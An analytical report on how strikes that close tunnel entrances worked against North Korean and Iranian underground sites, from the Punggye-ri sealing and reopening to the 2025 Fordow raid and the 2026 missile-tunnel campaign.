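The much larger Hyunmoo-5 is meant for deep bunkers, including the leadership's. South Korea first showed this ballistic missile publicly on 1 October 2024. Its warhead weighs about 8 tonnes, several times what most ballistic missiles carry. The defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said in October 2025 deployment would begin by the end of that year.

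South Korean press reports have said the Hyunmoo-5 can destroy bunkers more than 100 metres underground. That is very doubtful in hard rock, because the depth is more than twice Hart's best case for conventional bombs, and the missile's higher speed increases penetration only up to a point. The missile would probably be more useful against shallower bunkers, or for bringing down a large amount of rock on an entrance.

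### How long the guns could keep firing

Published estimates of the death toll differ widely. In *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality*, a study for the Nautilus Institute, Cavazos (2012) estimated that an artillery attack could kill about 64,000 people on the first day, most of them in the first three hours. He assumed that South Korean and American forces would destroy roughly 1 per cent of the guns an hour, leaving about three-quarters of them after a day. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, estimated that 30,000 to 300,000 people could die in the first days of a war fought only with conventional weapons.

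*North Korean Conventional Artillery* (Barnett et al., 2020), a RAND study, reports that North Korea has nearly 6,000 artillery systems within range of major South Korean population centres. It estimates that one hour of fire along the whole border could kill or injure more than 200,000 people.

These estimates model a hypothetical war, and their results depend heavily on what the guns aim at and how quickly people reach shelter. In all of them, most of the harm comes early. At 1 per cent an hour, even a completely successful campaign against the guns would come too late for most of the victims. Closing entrances could in principle work faster, because the attacker does not have to wait for each gun to emerge, but only if the missiles are ready, the positions are known and most of the strikes succeed. None of the estimates supports the idea that South Korea could stop the guns before they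 did serious damage.

### Punggye-ri: sealed in 2018

No one has tested these plans in war, but North Korea has closed and reopened one of its own tunnels in view of satellites. It conducted all six of its nuclear tests at Punggye-ri, in the mountains of the north-east. The slopes there are so steep that even a short horizontal tunnel ends up deep under rock.

The site has four tunnels. North Korea used Tunnel 1 for its first test, in 2006, and then abandoned it. The next five tests took place in branches of Tunnel 2. Tunnels 3 and 4 were ready for tests but still unused when North Korean engineers blew up the entrances to Tunnels 2, 3 and 4 on 24 May 2018, shortly before a summit with the United States. Foreign journalists watched. DW's *North Korea blows up tunnels at nuclear test site* (2018) reported that North Korea had not invited international inspectors.

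The government announced that it had collapsed all the tunnels and completely closed their entrances, but the evidence supports only the second claim. Officials showed the journalists a plan that marked three explosions in each tunnel, one at the entrance and two further in, all before the point where the tunnel branches, according to *More Potential Questions About the Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destruction* (2018) from 38 North, a website that analyses satellite images of North Korea. Photographs show charges of roughly 5 kilograms set into the tunnel walls. 38 North concluded that the branches were probably intact. A South Korean reporter at the scene told colleagues that "only the entrance parts collapsed", according to The Korea Times (2018).

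38 North's *The Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destroyed* (2018) points to some evidence of a secondary entrance close to the main entrance of Tunnel 3, where trees and shadows made it hard to see. North Korea acknowledged and destroyed only the main entrance.

Most outside experts thought North Korea could reverse the closure quickly. Before the explosions, Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute told Fortune (2018) that the horizontal layout would make sealed entrances relatively easy to reopen. The day after the explosions, Albright predicted in *Institute Statement on the Dismantlement of Punggye-ri* (2018) that testing could probably resume after "some weeks or months of work". In October 2019 the chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff, Park Han-ki, told parliament that restoration would take at least several weeks. He thought Tunnels 3 and 4 could be used again but that reusing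 Tunnels 1 and 2 would be difficult, according to CSIS's *Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2019).

The tunnels stayed sealed for more than three years. 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2021) found guards on patrol, probable radiation monitoring and repairs to a flooded road, but no attempt to reopen a tunnel.

### Punggye-ri: reopened in 2022

Activity began to increase in December 2021, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Developments at the DPRK's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site since December 2021*. Workers put up the first new building near Tunnel 3 between late February and early March 2022, and the IAEA dates the start of digging to early March.

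The crews went around the old entrance instead of clearing it. According to CSIS's *Punggye-ri Update* (2022), South Korean officials, speaking anonymously, said that work had started at the old entrance but stopped abruptly, and that the crews then dug a new one to one side. The explosions had fractured the rock around the original entrance, and 38 North judged in *Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022) that North Korea had probably chosen to dig in more stable ground. Open Nuclear Network placed the digging close to the secondary entrance, so the crews may have had an older opening to work from. On 26 April, 38 North found the original entrance still blocked.

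By then the crews had levelled the ground outside the new portal, built a vehicle ramp and put up eight small buildings and sheds. According to CSIS, an image from 17 May showed a probable compressor and pump house about 45 metres from the portal, with cables running into the tunnel. The IAEA thought the excavation might have been complete by May. The US State Department had said on 6 May that the site could be ready for a test that month. By September the American and South Korean governments judged that preparations at Tunnel 3 were finished, CSIS reported.

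Tunnel 3 was therefore closed for almost four years, but reopening it took about three months of digging, or five counting from the first activity in December. The forecasts of weeks or months were about right. The rubble accounted for little of the delay, because North Korea was not trying to get back in for most of that time.

A strike that collapses the first few metres of a tunnel leaves the rest available to anyone who can reach it through fresh rock, so the attacker has to watch the whole hillside for new digging. Satellites picked up the work at Punggye-ri within weeks, but in May 2022 the crews were spreading the excavated rock on nearby roads, probably to strengthen them. 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022) notes that this made it difficult to estimate how far they had dug.

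Three months is only a rough guide to how long reopening a tunnel would take in a war. The North Koreans placed their own charges inside the tunnels, where explosives bring down more rock than they would outside, but they may also have wanted to keep the option of returning. Nobody bombed the crews who reopened the site or forced them to hurry. A gun tunnel is probably shorter than a test tunnel, and soldiers trying to get a gun out would accept a rougher passage than engineers preparing a nuclear test. Iran's crews had to dig out missile tunnels under threat of further attack in 2026, so their results are a better guide to wartime reopening.

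The road to Tunnel 4 was open again by September 2022, and workers had put up new structures beside its collapsed portal by May 2023, according to Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2024). But their April 2024 update found no new activity at any of the tunnels. Experts think the 2018 explosion blocked only a short section of Tunnel 4 too. North Korea may have had little need for a second tunnel with Tunnel 3 available.

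No outsider has inspected the repaired tunnel, and North Korea has not used it for a test. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's board that September, still described the site as prepared to support a nuclear test.

### Kumchang-ri: the empty tunnels

The purpose of the tunnels at Punggye-ri was known, but American intelligence agencies were unsure about another large underground site at Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that the agencies suspected it of being a secret nuclear facility. Satellites had shown extensive digging, and analysts feared the site would house a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, in breach of a 1994 agreement that had frozen the North's known nuclear work.

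North Korea denied the allegation and at first demanded $300 million for a visit. After months of talks, North Korea and the United States agreed on access in March 1999, while the United States increased its food aid. An American team visited the site in May and found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex. The State Department reported in June that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant, and that its layout was unsuitable for a reactor of the kind North Korea had built. The site could have held a nuclear facility only after substantial changes. A second team visited in May 2000 and found it much the same.

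The analysts had correctly identified a large underground site but were wrong about what was in it. The error took months of diplomacy to resolve and strained the 1994 agreement. Bombing the entrances in 1998 would have been much worse. The United States would have risked a war to close an empty tunnel, and the rubble would have kept inspectors from discovering the mistake. When no plutonium came out of Kumchang-ri afterwards, officials might well have concluded that the attack had worked.

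## Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, 2009 to June 2025

American analysts had misjudged what was inside Kumchang-ri. They knew much more about Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain in central Iran, because international inspectors had been visiting it since 2009. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Fordow and the Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz and Isfahan. Their targets included the air shafts at Fordow, the electricity supply at Natanz and the tunnel entrances at Isfahan.

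### Fordow and the 15-year study

Iran began building Fordow in secret, perhaps as early as 2002. Using Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018, Albright, Pabian and Stricker concluded in *Summary of Report* that Iran had designed the plant to make weapon-grade uranium. The leaders of the United States, France and Britain revealed the plant's existence on 25 September 2009. IAEA inspectors visited about a month later and saw two halls deep in a tunnel complex. Albright and colleagues matched tunnel diagrams from the seized documents to the entrances on satellite images.

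The Fordow plant is 29 kilometres north of Qom. According to CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*, it covers about 54,000 square feet (5,000 square metres) and was believed to house 3,000 centrifuges. They were arranged in 16 cascades, groups in which uranium gas passes from one machine to the next. By 2025 Fordow was Iran's main site for enriching uranium to 60 per cent, below the roughly 90 per cent that bomb-makers prefer.

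Most public estimates put 80 to 90 metres of rock above Fordow's halls, about twice Hart's best case for conventional bombs. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, estimated the depth at half a kilometre after a visit, according to Energy Connects' *Key Iran Nuclear Enrichment Site of Natanz Shows No Sign of Breach*. These figures are hard to reconcile unless he meant a deeper part of the complex. CSIS's *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility* took him to mean that there might be additional facilities far below the known ones.

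CSIS counted six tunnel entrances at Fordow, while The New Arab's *Why only US bunker-buster bombs can strike Iran's Fordow nuclear facility* counted five and a concealed ventilation shaft. Concealing the shaft probably did little to keep it secret because, according to KVIA, workers were still digging what experts believed to be a ventilation shaft in 2009, the year the site became public.

American planners had long studied those shafts. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described their work at a Pentagon briefing on 26 June 2025, four days after the American attack (Iran Watch, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman Gen. Dan*, 2025). He said that in 2009 an officer from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency saw photographs of a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. The officer and a colleague then studied that one site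 for more than 15 years. They examined its geology, the excavated rock, the source of the building materials, the vent and exhaust shafts, the electrical system and the environmental controls, and tracked the equipment going in and out.

Caine described this work in terms of functional defeat, saying the team understood which elements of the target it had to hit "to kill its functions". But the two officers decided that the United States had no weapon that could destroy Fordow, and they worked with industry on the 30,000-pound Massive Ordnance Penetrator (GBU-57). The bomb was already in development when Tegnelia described it to the Senate in 2008, so the officers presumably adapted it to Fordow rather than starting the project. Caine said the programme had made hundreds of test shots.

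### Natanz loses its power

On 13 June 2025, the first day of its air war on Iran, Israel attacked Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment plant, where roughly 15,000 centrifuges were running underground. The plant is much shallower than Fordow. In *The Challenges Involved in Military Strikes Against Iran's Nuclear Programme*, written that spring for the British defence institute RUSI, Dolzikova and Bronk assumed that the plant's main halls were about 8 metres down.

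Israeli aircraft destroyed the substation, the main power supply building, the emergency supply and the backup generators. On 16 June the IAEA told its board that it had no indication of a physical attack on the underground hall, but that the loss of power "may have damaged the centrifuges there". In an interview the same day, Grossi said the machines had probably been "severely damaged if not destroyed altogether", according to the BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025).

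A power failure can break centrifuges because they spin so fast. Most other machines stop when the electricity fails and start again when it returns.

A gas centrifuge spins a tall, thin cylinder, called the rotor, inside a casing that pumps keep almost empty of air. The heavier uranium isotope collects towards the rotor's wall and the lighter one nearer the middle. The rim of the rotor moves at about the speed of sound or faster. Anything on the rim accelerates towards the centre at v²/r, where v is the rim speed and r the radius. For a rotor 10 centimetres across with a rim speed of 340 metres a second, this is about 2.3 million metres per second squared, or more than 200,000 times gravity. The rotor has to stay almost perfectly balanced, because if one side of the rim is one gram heavier than the other, the extra gram pulls sideways with about the force of a 230-kilogram weight.

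Every rotor also has certain speeds at which it bends and shakes, as a washing machine shudders at one point while its drum slows. Long rotors have several such speeds below their working speed. Operators normally draw off the uranium gas first, then use the motors to control the slowdown and take the rotors quickly through the dangerous speeds. Energy Connects reported that stopping a plant's machines can take days.

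In a sudden power failure, the operators lose control of the centrifuge motors and the pumps stop. The rotors coast down and may spend too long at the speeds where they shake most. If air leaks in or uranium gas settles unevenly on the walls, the rotors become less balanced. A rotor that touches its casing can break apart, and the fragments and escaping gas may damage the machines around it. Backup generators give the operators time to stop the machines properly, but Israel destroyed those too.

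Some machines may survive, since the damage depends on how fast they were turning and whether the operators had begun to stop them. The IAEA's wording, "may have damaged", was therefore sensible. According to CSIS, a power cut at the same plant had also set back enrichment in 2021.

Within days the evidence from Natanz became less clear. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025), published on 19 June, reported that further study of satellite images had shown direct impacts on the underground halls. Grossi told the UN Security Council the next day that the main hall appeared to have been attacked with ground-penetrating munitions on 13 June, the day the power failed (IAEA, 2025). On 22 June American bombers also hit the plant with two of their largest ground-penetrating bombs, and the agency found both holes above the underground halls.

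Nobody can now separate the damage done by the power cut from the damage done by the bombs. The power cut alone would have stopped enrichment at Natanz, and it probably broke some machines. But the first reports, on which many later accounts rely, attributed too much of the damage to the power cut, because the agency had not yet seen that bombs had hit the hall.

If the power cut did break the centrifuges, restoring power would not restart the plant. Iran would need thousands of new machines, and the attackers had also targeted the places that made them. Strikes destroyed two buildings for centrifuge components at a workshop in Karaj and hit another in Tehran where Iran made and tested advanced rotors. Repair crews would also have to work in a contaminated hall. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas inside the machines, reacts with moisture in the air to form toxic compounds, which the IAEA considered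 the main concern inside the plant.

### Proposals for closing Fordow

Israel had no bomb that could reach the halls at Fordow. For nine days after the first strikes, it was unclear whether the United States would join the war, and analysts proposed several ways to stop the plant without destroying it.

Most of these analysts considered attacking Fordow's connections to the surface. Richard Nephew, a former State Department official, listed ventilation shafts, doorways and power generation as possible targets in the Washington Institute's *The United States May Destroy the Fordow Enrichment Plant*. David Albright thought Israel could make Fordow unusable by knocking out its ventilation and entry points, according to JINSA's *Does Israel Need to Strike Fordow*. Heather Williams of CSIS discussed five options and thought Israeli sabotage was underappreciated. Her first example was cutting Fordow's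 power. She said a power cut had destroyed Natanz the week before, but the IAEA soon gave a more complicated account.

John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, wanted to close the entrance and the air shafts. "If you can't breathe, you can't enrich uranium," he said in the Washington Examiner's *US bunker-buster bomb not the only option to take out Iran Fordow*. The crew does need air, but the centrifuges run in a near-vacuum and need none, although the plant has to remove heat from its motors and other equipment. Fordow could also draw some air through its half a dozen tunnel entrances, so an attacker would have to close those as well.

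The main objection was that any closure would be temporary. Bolton expected Israel to need "preventative maintenance every couple months". Alex Plitsas of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the newspaper that entombing Fordow would commit Israel to constantly suppressing attempts to get back in, and called it the least ideal option. Three months earlier, Dolzikova and Bronk had written that if the tunnels were collapsed, Iran would start digging almost immediately unless there were regular follow-up strikes.

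Nephew estimated that Fordow could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in five to six days, so an attacker who kept the plant closed for months and then failed to stop a single week of operation might have failed altogether. This assumes that the centrifuges and their uranium were still intact behind the rubble. Destroying the centrifuges was therefore attractive, because it would not have to be repeated every few months.

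According to CSIS, Iran had sealed all six tunnel entrances with rock and sand before the American raid. Satellite images from 19 June show 16 dump trucks outside the tunnels. Caine said Iran had also tried to cover the shafts with concrete in the days before the raid. Blocking the entrances cut off Iran's own access for a while, but it gave protection against blast coming down the tunnels. Iranian crews could presumably remove loose rock and sand more easily than a collapsed roof.

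### The attack through the shafts

American B-2 bombers attacked shortly after two in the morning on 22 June, Iranian time. They dropped 14 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, the first used in combat. Two fell on Natanz and the other 12 on Fordow, six at each of two ventilation shafts.

Caine explained the plan four days later. The first bomb at each shaft knocked off the concrete cap. The next four were to enter the open shaft, travel down it at more than 1,000 feet (300 metres) a second and explode in what he called the "mission space". The sixth was a spare in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed. Each bomb had its own heading, impact angle and fuse setting. Caine said the damage came mainly from blast and overpressure (a sudden rise in air pressure) "ripping through the open tunnels and destroying critical hardware".

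The plan makes sense because a bomb can get through so little rock. In NPR's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025), science journalist Geoff Brumfiel estimated the bomb's reach using an equation from the National Research Council's 2005 study. The bomb might go down 80 metres in silty clay, but only about 8 in medium-strength rock. Five bombs in the same hole, each adding 8 metres, would get only halfway to Fordow's halls, although the later ones might go a little further through broken rock. A shaft that Iran had already dug through the mountain would avoid most of that problem.

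The attack combined functional and physical defeat. An attacker would normally hit an air shaft to cut off a facility's air, and several of the proposals for Fordow were of that kind. Here the planners sought physical defeat and used the shaft as a way into the halls. A bomb that exploded too high in the shaft to reach the centrifuges could still wreck the plant's ventilation. Targeting the shaft therefore provided a fallback, though Caine did not describe it that way.

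Outside analysts read the satellite images differently. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* counted six craters for 12 bombs and concluded that two bombs had hit each point. Brumfiel also thought the bombs had fallen in pairs, with the first cracking the rock for the second. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, briefing alongside Caine, said observers had mistaken the vents for strike points. He said that after the first bomb removed the cap, the other five went "down the center hole".

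If the bombs fell in pairs on six separate points, most of them had to go through rock and probably stopped well above the halls. The outcome depended on what lay at the bottom of the shafts if the Pentagon's account is right. A shaft may bend or contain blast valves, and the planners may have misunderstood the layout. Jeffrey Lewis warned at the time that such a misunderstanding could make even a flawless raid fail, according to *Pentagon Office That Designed Bombs for Iran Strikes*.

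The bombs could have broken the centrifuges without entering the halls. Grossi told his board on 23 June that he expected "very significant damage" at Fordow because of the size of the explosions and the "extreme vibration-sensitive nature of centrifuges" (IAEA). A shock that did not collapse the rock might still knock a spinning rotor into its casing. However, shock weakens quickly in rock. Raymond Jeanloz, who co-wrote the 2005 study, told NPR that fractures and gaps can also disperse a blast, and the position of the halls directly under the ridge probably gave them the most protection available.

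### The roads to Fordow and the tunnels at Isfahan

On 23 June Israel attacked Fordow again. Its military said it had struck "to obstruct access routes", according to AFP's *Israel says struck to 'obstruct access routes' to Iran's Fordo* (2025). The next day, IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025) reported hits on roads close to the underground facility and on one of its entrances. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said in its *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025) that the strikes might stop Iran from assessing the damage or removing material.

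A ceasefire ended the war on 24 June, and by 28 June an excavator was working near the southern group of impact points. ISW's *Iran Update, June 29, 2025* (2025) describes at least two new paths to the damaged shafts and vehicles on the access roads. An American weapons expert thought the crews might be filling in craters, surveying the damage and testing for radiation. Iran had therefore restored road access to the shafts within about five days, but no one was bombing the crews by then, and reaching the shafts is much easier than reopening the halls.

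Isfahan posed a different problem, because the main concern there was stored uranium. The complex had laboratories and conversion plants on the surface, and American officials believed that its tunnels held nearly 60 per cent of Iran's enriched stockpile. Bertrand and Cohen, in *US did not use bunker-buster bombs on one of Iran's nuclear sites*, reported that Caine had told senators the bombers left the site alone because it was so deep that the large penetrator bombs would probably not have worked.

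A submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan. Caine called the targets "key surface infrastructure". The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025) confirmed that the attack had damaged other buildings and hit entrances to the underground tunnels. The agency had no evidence that the material inside had been destroyed.

Stored uranium needs no power, so closing the entrances could at most keep Iran from moving it. Bertrand and Cohen report that Lewis found from satellite images that crews had cleared at least one entrance by the morning of 27 June, five days after the attack. Iran had sealed the entrances itself earlier, so some of the material the crews cleared may have been fill that Iran had put there.

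Five days is far less than the three months of digging at Punggye-ri, perhaps because the crews at Isfahan only had to move loose earth and rubble. Knowing that an attacker has hit an entrance is therefore little help in predicting how long it will stay closed. Iran later chose to bury the Isfahan entrances again.

Some Republican lawmakers said after a classified briefing that removing or destroying the uranium had never been part of the mission. Representative Michael McCaul believed that most of it was still in the facilities. Lewis thought the uranium might have been moved if it had been in the tunnels when Iran sealed them. The uranium in question was more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors had last verified a few days before the war.

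### Months or years

The dispute over the damage began on the night of the raid, when President Trump announced that the attack had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's key enrichment sites. But at a briefing on 22 June, Caine said it was "way too early" to say what might remain (Wasserbly, 2025, *US strikes Iranian nuclear infrastructure with GBU-57s and TLAMs*). Israeli military officials told the New York Times the same day that Fordow was badly damaged but not destroyed.

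On 24 June journalists reported a leaked assessment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the strikes had set the programme back only "a few months". According to NPR, the agency also found only limited damage to the advanced centrifuges at Fordow. Hegseth attacked the leak at the 26 June briefing. He said the analysts had written the assessment a day and a half after the strike, with low confidence and without coordinating with other agencies, and had said they needed weeks more data. He added that they had acknowledged "likely severe damage".

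Those are good reasons not to rely heavily on the estimate, but they apply equally to the confident claims on the other side. Hegseth said the document was a "restrike report", meant to help commanders decide whether to hit a target again. Analysts have to write such a report before they have much evidence, because commanders need it while aircraft are still available for another strike.

Later official estimates were much longer. On 25 June John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said new intelligence from a reliable source indicated that several key facilities had been destroyed and would take years to rebuild. Hegseth also quoted the Israeli military's chief of staff, who spoke of a setback of "years", and Israel's atomic energy commission, which thought the American attack had left Fordow inoperable. In early July a Pentagon spokesman estimated the setback at one to two years, "probably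 closer to two".

Much of the disagreement came from people estimating different things, since Iran could be months from a bomb even if its plants stayed closed for years. Ratcliffe was estimating how long it would take to rebuild the plants. The leaked assessment was about the delay to the whole programme, which could use surviving uranium and centrifuges elsewhere. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, argued after the classified briefing that the delay was only months if Iran still had the enriched material, some centrifuges and the ability to set them up quickly.

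The estimates of damage to Fordow itself are harder to reconcile. On 26 June Grossi told French radio that its centrifuges were "no longer operational", according to the Washington Examiner's *Centrifuges at Iran's Fordow 'no longer operational,' Grossi says* (2025). His agency had not been inside and relied on satellite images and its earlier knowledge of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright heads, thought it very likely that most of the machines were damaged or destroyed. It based this on where the bombs had landed and how the blast would have spread. ISW (2025) pointed out that the halls need not have collapsed for this to be true, though it had no basis for its own assessment.

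In August a Defense Department official cast doubt on the Pentagon's account of the shafts, telling the New York Times that the bombs had probably not entered the centrifuge chambers (Iran International, *Iran's centrifuges may have survived US strikes, NYT reports*, 2025). In July the Defense Threat Reduction Agency could not yet say whether they had. In September the Institute for Science and International Security, drawing on IAEA reports, counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Israel National News reported that there were no data on whether any had survived.

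These later findings are compatible. The bombs may have stopped short of the halls and still broken most of the machines through shock, or through blast travelling down what remained of the shafts. If so, the attack achieved much of its purpose, though not quite in the way Caine described. It is also possible that many machines stopped without breaking, and that "knocked out" includes some that Iran could recover. The claim that the raid obliterated the programme has the least support, because nobody has shown that it destroyed the stockpile, and the Pentagon itself soon spoke of a delay of one to two years.

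Little published since September 2025 settles what happened in the halls. In a later review, *Options for the United States to Resolve the Iran Nuclear Challenge*, CSIS judged that Iran's nuclear material was probably still deep underground and that bunker-busting bombs might only entomb it.

### What a closed entrance hides

The argument lasted so long partly because the damage was underground, where intelligence agencies found it hard to assess. Hegseth acknowledged the difficulty while rebuking the press, telling reporters that anyone who wanted to know what was going on at Fordow had "better go there and get a big shovel", because nobody was down there.

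Before the attack, analysts could learn about the plant by watching the equipment and lorries going in, and the IAEA had inspectors in the halls. Closing the entrances stopped the traffic and kept inspectors out. Wrecking the air shafts also removed a possible sign of activity, the warm air that a working plant gives off. A lack of visible activity could then mean either that the plant was ruined or that it was intact but nobody could reach it.

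Intelligence agencies can also learn about damage by eavesdropping on the other side's engineers or recruiting someone who has read their report, but only after the engineers have been inside. When Israel cut the roads to Fordow, it may have delayed Iran's own survey, and with it the best source of information about whether the American attack had succeeded. The attackers had to choose between keeping Iran out and learning what its engineers would find. Keeping Iran out was probably the better choice, because uranium may still have been inside.

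Closure is easier to check than destruction. Commercial satellite images showed the new tracks and the excavator at Fordow within a week, and an open tunnel at Isfahan even sooner. An attacker who only needs a site to stay closed can watch for digging and strike again. Bolton and Plitsas warned about this commitment before the raid. CSIS likewise expected the United States and Israel to monitor the sites holding the entombed uranium continually and be ready to attack if Iran tried to recover it.

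## Iran's missile tunnels in the 2026 war: entrances closed and dug out

The June 2025 raids covered three nuclear sites and lasted less than two weeks. In 2026 Israel and the United States tried to close the entrances to dozens of underground missile bases at once, and kept bombing while Iranian crews dug them out.

### The war and its ceasefires

Israel and the United States began the war with air strikes on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by launching missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and some of the drones damaged Amazon's data centres on 1 March. A ceasefire mediated by Pakistan took effect on 8 April, after 39 days.

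The ceasefire held only loosely. By 11 June American aircraft were carrying out a second round of new strikes, and Iran was firing at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to Associated Press' *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum giving them 60 days to negotiate a permanent settlement. Later that month, the United States struck coastal targets after an attack on a commercial ship, and the two countries again agreed to stop, according to D'Urso's *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes* (2026).

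President Trump declared the ceasefire over on 8 July. Fighting followed, and both sides halted their attacks in late July, according to Associated Press' *US pauses attacks on Iran for a second straight day* (2026). The memorandum expired on 17 August with no permanent deal in sight, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026).

Most of the published evidence about the missile tunnels comes from the first 39 days of the war, when crews were digging while under attack, and from the weeks after 8 April, when they could work in relative safety.

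### Why the attackers chose the entrances

Iran keeps much of its ballistic missile force in underground bases that its officials call "missile cities". There are dozens of them, according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, and almost all have roads, buildings and entrances that analysts can find in satellite photographs. The American and Israeli militaries had spent years locating the bases.

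Most of the missiles are fired from lorry-mounted launchers, which have to return to the base to reload. CNN found that the attackers struck the entrances to stop launchers from coming out to fire or going back in to reload, according to Israel Hayom's *Satellite images reveal Iran restoring its missile cities* (2026). They also cratered the roads outside, so that a launcher that got out might still be unable to reach a firing position.

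Analysts told the Journal that the strikes hit the surface instead of the halls because Iran had many sites and the United States had few bombs that could reach underground. More bombs would have helped only at the shallower bases. According to Gulf News, many of the sites lie beneath hundreds of metres of rock, far more than any conventional bomb can get through. An American military official told the New York Times, as Ynetnews reported, that many of the missiles were in granite mountains that aircraft could hardly destroy, so American forces often bombed the ground around a site and buried it.

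The attackers were also short of time because Israel, the United States and the Gulf states were using up the interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles. The Journal reported that the Pentagon needed to cripple Iran's missile force before the interceptors ran out. A temporary closure could be enough, as it could against North Korea's guns, because a launcher stuck behind rubble can't fire missiles that defenders would need to intercept.

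### The verdict of the first week

Less than a week into the war, the Journal wrote that Iran's decades of digging were "beginning to look like a blunder". American and Israeli aircraft, many of them drones, were circling over the bases and attacking launchers as they emerged. Most of Iran's air defences were out of action, so slow surveillance aircraft could stay over some bases and call in a strike only when something moved.

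Satellite images from around Shiraz, in southern Iran, show several launchers that had left an underground base and reached a nearby canyon, where aircraft destroyed them before they fired. A reddish plume beside one of them on 2 March suggested that nitric acid, a missile propellant ingredient, was leaking. Fire appeared to have spread through the canyon.

Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research group, thought the idea of a missile city was itself flawed. Launchers are hard to attack because they move and hide. A launcher parked behind an entrance the enemy has already located is "no longer mobile, and easier to hit". Iran seems to have partly agreed, since it apparently moved some missiles and launchers out of the bases before the war.

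US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said on 4 March that Iranian missile launches had dropped 86 per cent in four days. That figure comes from one of the attackers, but there were also fewer large salvos after the first days.

Blocked tunnels probably contributed to the fall, but it is hard to say how much, and nobody has published an estimate. Aircraft had also destroyed many launchers in the open, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, spoke of hundreds of missiles, launchers and drones destroyed. Crews who could see aircraft overhead may have stayed inside even where the way out was clear. The Journal also suggested that Iran might be saving its most powerful missiles for a last resort.

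The strikes did not always work. At a base near Isfahan, a satellite photographed an undamaged launcher driving past a fresh crater on 1 March, which suggested that a bomb had just missed it. By the next day bombs had hit both sets of entrances there, but Lair said it was unclear whether they had collapsed. The evidence was stronger at Tabriz, where strikes in the first 48 hours buried the entrances to a tunnel network, according to *Details on four of Iran's largest ballistic missile bases* (2026) by Alma, an Israeli research centre.

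Israel had damaged the surface of the Isfahan and Tabriz bases in June 2025. According to Alma, Iran had since rebuilt multiple structures at Isfahan, and the attackers had destroyed at least one of them again by 1 March. So the attackers had seen before the war began that this sort of damage lasted months at most.

### CNN's wartime count

The best public evidence on the whole set of bases comes from two CNN studies of satellite images. The first, done during the war, covered 107 tunnels at 27 underground bases and found bomb damage at 77 per cent of the tunnel entrances CNN could see. Ynetnews' *This is how Iran's underground missile cities operate* attributes that percentage to CNN and adds that construction equipment reached the sites within days. The numbers of bases and tunnels come from the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy, which cites The Statesman, an Indian newspaper. The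 site's article says the equipment arrived 48 hours after a strike.

The 77 per cent figure counts entrances that bombs hit, but a bomb can crater the ground at a tunnel mouth without blocking it. The figure also leaves out any entrance CNN could not see, which would include the ones Iran had hidden best.

The 23 per cent of entrances that escaped damage may have mattered more. A missile base with several entrances into the same tunnels can keep operating through any one of them, so an attacker gains little by closing most of them. If the 107 tunnels had roughly one visible entrance each, about 25 entrances escaped damage, nearly one for every base, though they were surely not spread that evenly. If the misses had fallen at random, a base with four entrances would have had about a 65 per cent chance of keeping at least one undamaged (1 − 0.77⁴). Planners presumably tried to close whole bases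 and did better than chance, but CNN's percentage does not show how much better.

Iran's crews also dug during the war. They worked "at great peril", and the attackers often struck their equipment, according to a CNN passage quoted in Mediaite's *Satellite Imagery Shows Iran's Speedy Recovery After US Strikes*. CNN reported that this digging let Iran keep firing missiles throughout the war, though at much lower rates. Some of the missiles probably came from launchers that had left the bases beforehand or used entrances the bombs had missed.

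### CNN's count in May

CNN published its second study on 31 May, 53 days after the ceasefire. The study compared entrances that strikes had blocked with later images of them. It used commercial images from Airbus Defence and Space, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran Able To Resume Ballistic Missile Strikes On Israel*. Iran had reopened 50 of 69 entrances (72 per cent) at 18 underground facilities. Crews had filled almost all the craters in the roads and repaved the surface at two sites, using bulldozers, front-end loaders and dump trucks.

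The two studies' figures cannot be subtracted from each other. Seventy-seven per cent of 107 would be about 82 struck entrances, more than the 69 in the second study, which covered nine fewer sites. Some reports also misstated the result. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, opened its article by saying that Iran had regained access to at least 50 facilities, but the figure refers to entrances.

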